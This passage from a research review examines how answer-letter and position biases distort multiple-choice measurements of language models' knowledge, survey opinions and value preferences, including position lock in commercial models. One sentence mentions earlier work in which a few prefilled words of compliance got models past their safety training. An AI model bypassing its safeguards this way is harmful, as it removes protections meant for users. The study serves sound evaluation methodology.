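The size of the bias on factual questions is also a poor guide to its effect on preferences. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that being option A is worth 1.0 logits. If a model knows an answer well enough to favour it by 4 logits, it gives that answer a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.95 in the other, so shuffling the options doesn't change the answer a benchmark would record. In a close choice, as the additive model showed, the same bias can determine which letter the model picks. Questions about values can easily produce close choices, so a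 model may pass a shuffled law exam and still answer questions about values by letter.

The bias may also differ in size between factual tests and values questionnaires. On a factual question, a model may have to guess because it lacks the relevant knowledge, whereas on a values question it may interpret both options correctly and have almost no preference between them. A prior that PriDe estimates on MMLU could therefore correct too much or too little on a values questionnaire, so an experimenter using PriDe there should estimate the prior from the questionnaire itself.

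## Comparisons of the answer letter with what the model writes

Reordering the options compares a model's letters with one another. Researchers can also compare the letter with the answer in the model's full reply. The two can differ in several ways. The highest-ranked letter at the first token may not be the letter the model goes on to write. A letter given at once may differ from the answer the model reaches after reasoning. A choice from a list may also differ from what the model would write if it saw no options. Reading the letter at the point where the model writes its answer largely fixes the first mismatch, but it doesn't remove the effects of reasoning or of the list.

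### How the first token and the reply come apart

Developers tune chat models to answer conversationally, so a reply may open with a word like "Sure" even when the prompt asks for a letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the least common multiple of 4 and 10, with 14, 20, 40 and 60 as options A to D. The model's reply opens with "Sure!" and gives C (40) as the answer, though the correct answer is B (20). An experimenter who reads only the first token would ignore "Sure" and compare the small probabilities of the four letters. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.97, "B" 0.015 and "C" 0.010, the experimenter would record B, although the model wrote C.

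A refusal causes a similar error, because some letter always ranks highest even when the reply declines to choose. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that an opening letter can also mislead, since a reply might begin "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article.

If the model always writes its most probable token, these cases explain every mismatch. A reply that opens with a letter opens with the most probable one, so the two answers must agree unless the letter is the article "A" or the reply later switches to another answer. The mismatch rate therefore depends mainly on how often replies open with something other than a letter.

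Some recent models open their replies in almost the same way every time. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the experimenters forced it to begin with less likely tokens, it solved about as many problems as before, so the opening had little to do with the answer. Those problems had no lettered options, but if a lettered prompt triggered the same opening, the letters would have a combined probability of at most 0.005.

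### First tokens and written answers in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch in six models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral. They used 414 survey questions about public issues from the Pew Research Center and asked each one ten times with the options shuffled. The loosest instruction was to select one option. Stricter ones were to give only a single letter, or to start the answer with one. A fourth included a dummy question with the answer "C". The researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a small language model on them to identify the option chosen in each reply.

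The mismatch was 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Stricter instructions reduced it in five of the six models but did not eliminate it. The dummy question mostly increased the mismatch. With it in the prompt, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while the written answers stayed more evenly spread.

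Refusals explain much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, counting replies that either declined to answer or picked the survey's own "Refused" option. The 70B model refused less than 10% of the time. But a considerable mismatch remained after the researchers set refusals aside, and it also appeared on MMLU, where most questions are uncontroversial. The table combines MMLU results from both 2024 papers, which used the same instruction to give only one letter.

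| Model | Mismatch (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Gemma answered half the questions correctly in writing, but its first-token answers scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so the first-token method read the letters before the model was ready to write one. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried reading the third token for Gemma instead, and the second for the Llama models, whose replies start with a space. This made the letters slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

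They also used entropy to measure how much answers changed when they reordered the options. Entropy is zero if a model picks the same content every time. For Llama 2 7B, it was 1.04 when measured from the first token and 0.68 from the text, and for Gemma it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, whose letter and text rarely differed, it was 0.52 either way. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers also showed less selection bias than letters corrected with PriDe.

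The survey questions gave a similar result. Under the loosest instruction, Llama 2 7B's answers had an entropy of 1.19 when read from the first token and 0.41 when read from the text. But some of that stability probably came from refusals, since the model refused about half the time and a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. Mixtral's written answers, however, were less stable than its letters, with an entropy of 0.68 against 0.52.

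These models are more than two years old, and their mismatch rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the results show that the mismatch rate varies greatly between models given the same instruction, so an experimenter has to measure it for each new model.

### Making the letter come first

An experimenter can also prefill the model's reply, which means writing its beginning so that the natural next token is a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on 14 benchmarks with eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows how often an option letter was the most probable token on MMLU, and how accurate the models were when the experimenters ranked only the letters.

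| Model | Letter is top token, no prefix (%) | With prefix (%) | Accuracy, no prefix (%) | With prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Prefilling made a letter much more likely to be the top-ranked first token, although Phi-4 still ranked some other token higher on most questions. Without the prefix, a letter was Phi-4's most likely first token on only 10.7% of the questions, yet its highest-ranked letter was correct on 76.4%. The ranking of the letters can therefore be quite informative even when the model would have started with another word. This strongly supports the first-token method, but it does not hold for every model. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 33.9% without the prefix and 72.1% with it.

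A plain instruction to answer only with one of the options raised Gemma 2's accuracy to 70.2% but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%. Prefilling was more dependable. It raised every model's average over the 14 benchmarks, though it lowered some individual scores. For example, the older Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions.

On three benchmarks, Cappelletti and colleagues also had the models answer in free text and used other language models to match each reply to an option. The prefilled letters were often as accurate as these replies. But they could be equally accurate without agreeing on every question, and agreement is what matters when a question has no correct answer.

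Prefilling can also produce a letter from a model that would have refused a question about values, because it makes refusal unlikely. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes earlier work in which a few prefilled words of compliance got models past their safety training. A letter obtained by prefilling shows which option the model picks when made to answer, but the experimenter still needs replies without the prefix to learn whether it would have answered. The paper also found that a generic opening did not help on open-ended factual questions, so the accuracy gains on lettered tests probably come from getting the answer into the expected form.

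### Immediate choices and reasoned answers

A letter that matches the written letter may still differ from the answer the model would reach after thinking. On MMLU, reasoning made most answers less dependent on the order of the options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that reasoning also makes answers better measures of opinion. The study gave ten open models descriptions of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany and had the models predict each person's vote or attitudes. It compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million responses in all.

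The table shows five of these methods. The answer prefix was "My answer is". In restricted choice, the model filled in a short form that could contain only a valid option. Restricted reasoning added a space for reasoning before the answer. In the open-ended method, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The survey columns show the change in F1 score relative to the first-token method. The F1 score measures correct prediction from 0 to 1 and gives each option equal weight. The last column shows how well the largest models' answers agreed when the options were reversed or had letters added, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

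| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Answer prefix | +0.013 | +0.069 | +0.059 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
| Open-ended | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |

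Restricted choice did much better than the first token, and adding reasoning made it slightly worse on the three voting surveys. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model write out a choice in a suitable form. Part of the improvement came from getting valid answers. The first-token method often gave invalid responses, which Ahnert and colleagues counted as wrong. These were especially common with reasoning models, even though the researchers read the first token after the reasoning. The small effect of the prefix shows that the benefits Cappelletti and colleagues found on knowledge tests do not automatically extend to surveys.

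The scores measure how well a model predicts other people, which is a different task from reporting its own view. Reasoning could make a model's own opinion more considered without improving its predictions of votes. The agreement figures are more relevant to preferences because they measure stability. A written choice from a list was about as stable as a free reply.

### Listed options and free answers

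The options themselves may change the answer. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three models 360 questions about short scenes involving a man and a woman. Half of the scenes did not give enough information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". The models answered in free text and from lettered lists, with the options in all six orders. The researchers sampled ten written replies for each version, so their lettered results do not use first-token probabilities.

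The bias score for the unanswerable scenes is the share of replies that wrongly name a person, multiplied by a measure of how strongly those replies favor the stereotype. This measure runs from −100% if they all go against the stereotype to +100% if they all follow it.

| Model | Bias, lettered | Bias, free text | "Unknown", lettered (%) | "Unknown", free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +1.4 | 63.5 | 97.5 |
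| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +7.9 | 50.1 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | +9.2 | 79.0 | 66.3 |

Mistral goes from the most biased model to the least when the answer options are removed. Mistral and Llama both scored lower in free text because they named a person less often, but the replies that did name someone were no less stereotyped. Dividing each score by the share of such replies gives a lean towards the stereotype of about 45% with letters and 56% in free text for Mistral, and 31% and 41% for Llama. (Mistral's free-text figure rests on only about 90 replies.) Gemma named a person more often in free text, but its lean towards the stereotype was weaker, at about 27% compared with 51% with letters. A list of options can therefore change how often a model names a person as well as which answer it favours.

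The free-text results also depended on the prompt. When it asked for an explanation, Gemma's share of "unknown" replies rose from 54.9% to 77.7%. On a separate set of survey questions about gender, all three models' free-text answers were further from the distribution of human answers than their lettered answers were. This fits the results of Ahnert and colleagues, whose open-ended method predicted votes slightly less well than restricted choice, although both predicted them better than the first token did.

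Listing the possible answers can have a large effect on how many knowledge questions a model solves. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two wordings right. GLM4 9B, a Chinese open model, solved 47.7% of the test questions as multiple choice and 26.6% as open questions. It solved 76.7% in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

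This exaggerates the inconsistency. A model that guesses independently on three true-or-false wordings has a 50% chance of getting at least two right, so many questions solved in only one format may be lucky guesses. Recognising an answer in a list is also easier than recalling it. The training results are more informative. After training on all four formats, the model solved 19.6% of the questions in every format. A control model trained only on multiple-choice questions, with about half as many examples, improved to 53.2% on that format but still solved only 12.1% in all four. Controls with the same amount of training as this one, but on a mixture of formats, solved between 17.0% and 17.8% in all four. Practice with letters evidently improved the model's performance on lettered questions, but its answers didn't carry over to other formats.

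On questions about values, the answer a model would write may not be on the list. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) put 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models. The models rated proposed responses one at a time, chose between pairs in both orders, and wrote their own responses. They then chose between their own response and the supplied ones. On a scale where 1 means always choosing their own response in both orders and −1 means never doing so, the median was 0.79 among the 17 configurations with enough valid data. This suggests that the supplied options often left out what the models would have written, though the models may also have favoured their own style.

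Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, by how strongly each model's answers expressed them. The median correlation was 0.50 between the rankings from paired choices and from free text, and 0.73 between those from ratings and from paired choices. Ratings and choices unsurprisingly agree better, since both use supplied responses. The free-text correlation also depends on the program used to detect values in replies, and their main one detected values in only 53.1% of replies. This coverage was too low for them to claim that a model's choices and free answers express the same values.

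### The costs of relying on written answers

How often a person or program misreads a written reply depends on what they are trying to extract. Wang, Ma and colleagues first tried to identify which survey option a reply chose by matching strings of text, which was right 55% of the time. A Mistral model was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. After training on 80 labelled replies it was right 96% of the time, and after about 1,000 it reached 99%. Such a classifier may not work as well on replies in a new style. The smallest classifier that Wang, Hu and colleagues tested, when trained on survey answers, was 97% accurate on Mistral's replies but 79% on Gemma's.

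Free answers take more interpretation to judge than letters do. Liu and colleagues used a panel of three commercial models to mark answers as right or wrong. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95.3% of a sample, though all three annotators agreed with each other on only 87.8%. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that their annotating model sometimes recorded a reply as "unknown" when the model being tested had chosen someone, which would make free text look less biased than it was. Identifying values is harder still. Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring methods to the same replies, and two of them agreed with the reference method on the most prominent value in less than a third of cases. A conflict between a letter and a free answer about values may therefore come from an error in scoring the text.

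Sampling adds another error. If a model would choose an option in 60% of its replies, ten samples estimate that share with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Letter probabilities read directly from the model have no such error. More samples reduce the error on a single prompt, but not the effects of the wording or order of the options. *GYROval* cites an analysis in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites a comparison in which, for the same number of queries, using some to swap the options worked slightly better than using them all for repeats.

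Sampled replies may also misrepresent how strong a model's preference is. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared tuned models with their untuned versions when both had to produce answers in stated proportions. In all three model families, the tuned models missed the proportions by more, and their most common answer took up a larger share of the replies. A tuned model with a mild preference might therefore give the same answer almost every time. Tuning can concentrate letter probabilities in the same way, so this is not a reason to prefer letters.

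The most important reply to critics of the first-token method is that showing the options changes the question, whether the experimenter reads the first token or a written letter. In a small check of an earlier value benchmark that *GYROval* cites, five of six free replies from GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have recorded a side each time. The studies that *GYROval* reviews disagree about the effect of forcing a choice. One found that answers became close to random after correction for order and labels, another found stronger cultural leanings without fixed choices, and a third found fairly consistent answers across formats.

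*GYROval* keeps to one format, partly because Chetvergov and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.04 between questionnaire ratings and free text. This is a reasonable way to compare models under the same conditions, and it avoids averaging scores that may measure different things. But the result describes how a model chooses from that kind of list, so anyone who wants to know how it will answer an open question has to test it with open questions.

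## Forced choices about values and preferences

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers cannot detect a model's bias by counting its errors. They can still compare its answers across different orders of the options, or with people's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did both in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, testing 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the answer letters, rescaled them to sum to one, and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

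They summarised each set of answers by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread. In the census data, entropy differs a lot between questions. People split almost evenly on sex, but nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model (one not trained to follow instructions) had about the same entropy on both questions. Entropy rose with model size and varied more between models than between questions, which suggested that the answers depended little on the questions' content.

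The researchers then shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They defined a model's "A-bias" as its average probability for "A" minus the share expected without bias, so a model that gives "A" an average of 0.8 on a two-option question has a bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Reversing the options for the question about sex could change the population implied by GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female.

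### What remained after randomising the order

Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but were closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population or any single state. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

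A model whose answers are nearly uniform will best match whichever group answers most evenly. This is a simple explanation for some earlier findings about whose opinions models represent. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. On the surveys they used, these groups' answers were closer to uniform than those of the other income, political and religious groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship on about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and about 2,300 from international ones.

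The uniform averages do not establish that the models had no preferences. As the additive model showed, a small model that always answers "A" gets an even average whatever its weaker preferences are. The evidence for a lack of preferences is better for the larger base models, whose answers were often nearly uniform even before the shuffling. Those models could have had at most modest preferences and modest biases, although even a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. An even split is also a reasonable answer when the question is about a person the model knows nothing about. The study is therefore stronger evidence against matching models with demographic groups than against the idea that models have preferences.

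In a further test on base models, the researchers assigned letters to positions at random to separate letter bias from position bias. Letter bias was more common, and the preference for "A" tended to be stronger than that for the first option. The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because it often starts English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common opening word, small models favoured "I" instead. Labels such as R, S and N made letter bias somewhat less common but increased position bias considerably, so the order of the options still needs to be varied when neutral labels are used.

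### The strongest case for coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* offers the best evidence that lettered answers can express something organised. Mazeika and colleagues showed 18 open and 5 commercial models two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. After pooling the answers from both orders, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean. If outcome $x$ has mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, the probability of choosing it over $y$ equals the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

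$$z = \frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

For example, if the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 1, $z$ is 0.35 and the probability is 0.64. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a random selection and fitted the model. They then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

The researchers tested whether the choices were consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. When an outcome was a gamble, the larger models' utility for it was closer to the average utility of its possible results.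 Linear probes could predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations when the model was shown only that outcome, without a pair or any answer letters.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Models don't choose a letter when they write out an answer, so letter bias cannot explain the agreement.

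If a model always answered "A", averaging over both orders of the options would give 50% for every pair and produce no ranking. Coherent rankings are therefore strong evidence that the content of the options affects the choices. But many of the outcomes are far apart in value, and a model can rank an asteroid strike below a kayak without having settled views on contentious questions.

Some of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* depend on much finer measurements. The paper estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of $N$ lives as $a\ln N + b$ for each country. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $\exp(\Delta b/a)$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their constants. A rate of ten requires $\Delta b$ to be 2.3 times $a$, and an error in $\Delta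 b$ of only 0.7 times $a$ would halve or double the rate. After averaging, a letter bias that is the same for every pair should not reverse the direction of the trade, but it could change the exchange rate considerably.

### Whether a constant letter means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that even the leading models of the time sometimes gave the same letter when the two options were swapped. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference, and argue that the models have learned to express it by giving the same letter in either order.

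Mazeika and colleagues' clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders of the options. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. GPT-4o therefore favored the letter only when the two options were fairly close in value. Across many models, utilities fitted to both orders also predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted to one order, which the researchers call strong evidence for indifference.

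The additive model predicts the same results without any strategy, because a language model will give the same letter in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than its bias toward that letter. At $3,000, GPT-4o could mildly prefer the car or the money and still answer "A" in both orders.

Testing more closely spaced amounts would show how wide a range of sums leads the model to give the same letter in both orders. Suppose it answered "A" in both orders for every sum between $2,000 and $5,000. If that meant indifference, the model would value the car the same as $2,500 and also the same as $4,500, although it would presumably rather have $4,500 than $2,500. The model would have to be truly indifferent at only one sum in that range and have weak preferences at the others, even though it answered "A" throughout.

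The improvement in fit doesn't show which explanation is right either. The utility model has no term for letters, so any letter bias makes answers from a single order harder to fit, and averaging over both orders would help whatever the cause of the bias. The result does suggest, as both explanations predict, that the model chose the same letter in both orders mostly when the two options had similar utilities, because scoring pairs with very different utilities as 50–50 would probably have damaged the fit.

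Logits on clear choices could separate the two explanations. If the model answers "A" only to express indifference, swapping the options should not change the strength of a clear preference. If the bias is always present, swapping them should change the strength even when the choice stays the same. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments favour the second explanation. Across their models, an option's place in the list could change the value a model assigned to it, while the ranking of the options stayed relatively stable. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. Position bias therefore appears to be concentrated in near-ties because those are the choices it can reverse.

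The same models passed several standard tests of rational choice perfectly or almost perfectly. They ranked portfolios consistently and responded smoothly to gradual changes in the numbers. They did worse when both labels stood for the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster score this test as

$$R = \frac{2}{1+e^{|g|}},$$

where $g$ is the logit difference between the two labels at a temperature of 1. The score is 1 if there is no difference, and falls to 0.54 if the difference is 1.0. A model with that bias could still pass every test with a large difference between the options.

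Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although a consistent chooser should ignore it. In a questionnaire, an option that nobody is expected to choose may therefore change the measured preference between the others.

The portfolio study covers one narrow kind of choice and does not test GPT-4o's answers about cars and money. Still, an additive bias explains both sets of results with fewer assumptions than a learned way of expressing indifference does.

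### Position lock in nine commercial models

Won and colleagues tested what happens when researchers treat an even split as a lack of commitment. In July 2026, they gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly about work, in which two values conflicted, such as candour and care, or loyalty and fairness. The prompts were in Korean. They made the options similar in length and avoided cases where a law or contract would decide the matter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order.

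Their extremity index measures how consistently a model chose the same content:

$$E = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{q=1}^{18} 2\,|P_q-0.5|,$$

where $P_q$ is the share of all 40 answers to dilemma $q$ that chose a designated option. The index is 1 if the model always chose the same content within each dilemma, and 0 if every dilemma split evenly. The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter was the same in both orders. An exact tie did not count.

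| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

DeepSeek answered "B" 95% of the time, so its choice usually changed when the options were swapped. From the index alone, it would appear to have almost no preferences. GPT-5.5's letter changed with the order on all 18 dilemmas, as it should if the model was choosing by content.

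The correlation between the two columns is −0.986, mostly because of how Won and colleagues defined the measures. For a given dilemma, let $a_1$ be the share of "A" answers in one order and $a_2$ the share in the other. The dilemma then contributes $|a_1-a_2|$ to the sum. If the model always answers "B", both shares are 0 and the contribution is 0. If it always follows the content, one share is 1, the other is 0, and the contribution is 1. In a locked dilemma, both shares are on the same side of one half, so the contribution must be below 0.5 and is usually much smaller. A model with many locked dilemmas can therefore hardly have a high index. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the correlation as a discovery about the models.

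Scoring the locked and unlocked dilemmas separately is more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other 7. For Sonnet, the figures were 0.09 and 0.87. Both models therefore chose fairly consistently on some dilemmas, which the overall averages don't show. However, the figures for the unlocked dilemmas are somewhat inflated, because sorting by whether the letter changed tends to put the most consistent choices in that group.

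### The chance floor

A model without any letter bias can also appear locked. Suppose it picks randomly between the two options every time. In 20 draws, "A" gets a majority with probability 0.412, "B" does so with the same probability, and they tie with probability 0.176. The probability of the same majority letter in both orders is

$$2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339,$$

or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Won and colleagues call this the chance floor.

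DeepSeek's 18 locked dilemmas and Opus's 11 are more than chance would easily produce. The probability of getting at least 11 by chance is about 0.017. For Sonnet's 9 it is about 0.12, so Won and colleagues leave open whether Sonnet had a real lock. The floor is calculated for a model that chooses at random. A model with firm preferences and little bias should have almost no locked dilemmas, so a count below six does not indicate a problem.

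### How access changed the answers

Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. They then repeated the test through Anthropic's API, first without reasoning and then with reasoning at the highest effort setting. DeepSeek had originally answered through a program that left it little room to reason, and through an API it returned nothing unless it was allowed to reason.

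| Model | Measure | Original program | API without reasoning | API with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

The researchers describe this as a progression towards access that permits more reasoning. That description does not fit the first step for Opus, from 0.61 to 0.39, because reasoning was off both before and after it. The step changed the program and the instructions it adds to the prompt. It also accounts for the entire rise in Opus's extremity.

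To test whether such instructions matter, Won and colleagues added a generic prompt for an AI agent to the API requests. The prompt changed the probability of choosing the designated option by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. However, it did not bring Opus's answers closer to those from the subscriber program. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can shift the choices, but not what caused the original lock.

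In Opus's second step, from 0.39 to 0.22, the number of locked dilemmas fell from seven to four. Seven was already close to the chance floor. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 127 of 720 answers, and it never reasoned on nine of the dilemmas. The evidence for reasoning is stronger with DeepSeek, which went from 18 locked dilemmas to 4, but its program changed at the same time.

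Reasoning isn't always necessary to keep locked dilemmas rare. A later model, Claude Opus 5, never reasoned in English at the two lowest effort settings, and at most one dilemma was locked. Its extremity was above 0.92 at every setting. It had three locked dilemmas in a separate Korean test with reasoning enabled. For eight of the original models, translation into English also moved the average probability by about 0.20 and reversed between two and six of the 18 choices.

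These results make it harder to interpret a constant answer letter as indifference. By that interpretation, DeepSeek's original answers would show indifference on every dilemma, yet it made fairly consistent choices when it could reason. Reasoning may have produced preferences that the immediate answers lacked. Even then, a researcher who concluded from the original answers that DeepSeek was indifferent in general would have been wrong about how it answered when it could reason.

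### Refusals to choose a letter

Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws (10.3%) through the API without reasoning. It replied that a single letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation, or that it was not entitled to make the decision. It never refused through the subscriber program. The generic agent prompt also cut refusals from 85 to none in a direct comparison. The other three Claude models never refused through the API.

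A researcher using the subscriber program would therefore have recorded a choice every time and seen no sign that Opus sometimes objected to the question. Won and colleagues dropped the refusals when they calculated extremity. A figure calculated this way reflects the model's preferences only when it agrees to answer, so the refusal rate needs to appear next to it.

Refusals can also create false locks if software counts them as answers. Haiku declined to choose in 26 of its replies to one dilemma, writing, for example, "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The researchers' original program counted an A or B anywhere in a reply as an answer, which made the dilemma look locked. The false lock disappeared when they required replies to begin with the letter. Another reading error had made Gemini's extremity appear to be 0.11, but a clean collection gave 0.80.

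### The five-step check and what survives it

Won and colleagues recommend a check for any study of this kind:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, record whether the majority letter stays the same.
3. Report the share of locked questions with every extremity score.
4. Do not interpret a low score until the lock rate is low enough to meet a limit chosen in advance. Compare the uncertainty around the rate with the chance floor.
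5. If many questions are locked, also report extremity for the others, while making clear that this is only part of the test.

The fourth step guards against concluding that there is no lock just because none was detected. With only 18 questions, the estimate of the lock rate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate bias.

The most useful results that remain are clear disagreements between models. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only when two models fell on opposite sides of an even split, each by more than 0.1. They found 136 disagreements in 648 comparisons (36 pairs of models on 18 dilemmas), and 113 when they raised the margin to 0.16. Such disagreements account for 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and five of the other models. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 18 dilemmas. For Grok-3 and Fable 5, the interval runs from 38% to 92%.

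A partly locked model can produce such a disagreement, since the algebra above allows its average to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, but a fully locked model cannot, because its average is exactly one half. Partial locking is not a serious problem for measuring the direction of the choice, because averaging over both orders preserves that direction under the additive model.

Which option a model prefers can still depend on how researchers access it. Opus reversed 4 of its 18 choices between the subscriber program and the API. GPT-5.5's answers shifted by an average of only 0.008 between two access methods, but a third program shifted them by about 0.25 and reversed three choices. A comparison between companies' models can therefore reflect differences between the programs if researchers access each company's models differently.

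### Choices decided by content or by order

Studies that collect only one answer per order can sort their questions in a similar way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* does this with data from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The re-analysis counts an item as decided by content if the model picks the same text in both orders, and as decided by order if it picks the same position both times.

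In the 27 runs with the necessary records, the order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. One model chose the first text 11% of the time, and another chose it 92% of the time. The bias could also vary between runs of the same comparison. GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day. Removing the items decided by order changed the share of choices for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42.4 points.

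These labels are less certain than they sound, because each model answered only once in each order. Suppose a model has no position bias and randomly chooses the model-written text 80% of the time. It will pick different texts in the two orders with probability

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32,$$

so 32% of the items will seem to be decided by order. Among the rest, the model-written text will win 94% of the time. Removing the other items would exaggerate an 80% preference. The very high and very low rates for the first text are better evidence of position bias, because random choices without a bias would not produce them consistently.

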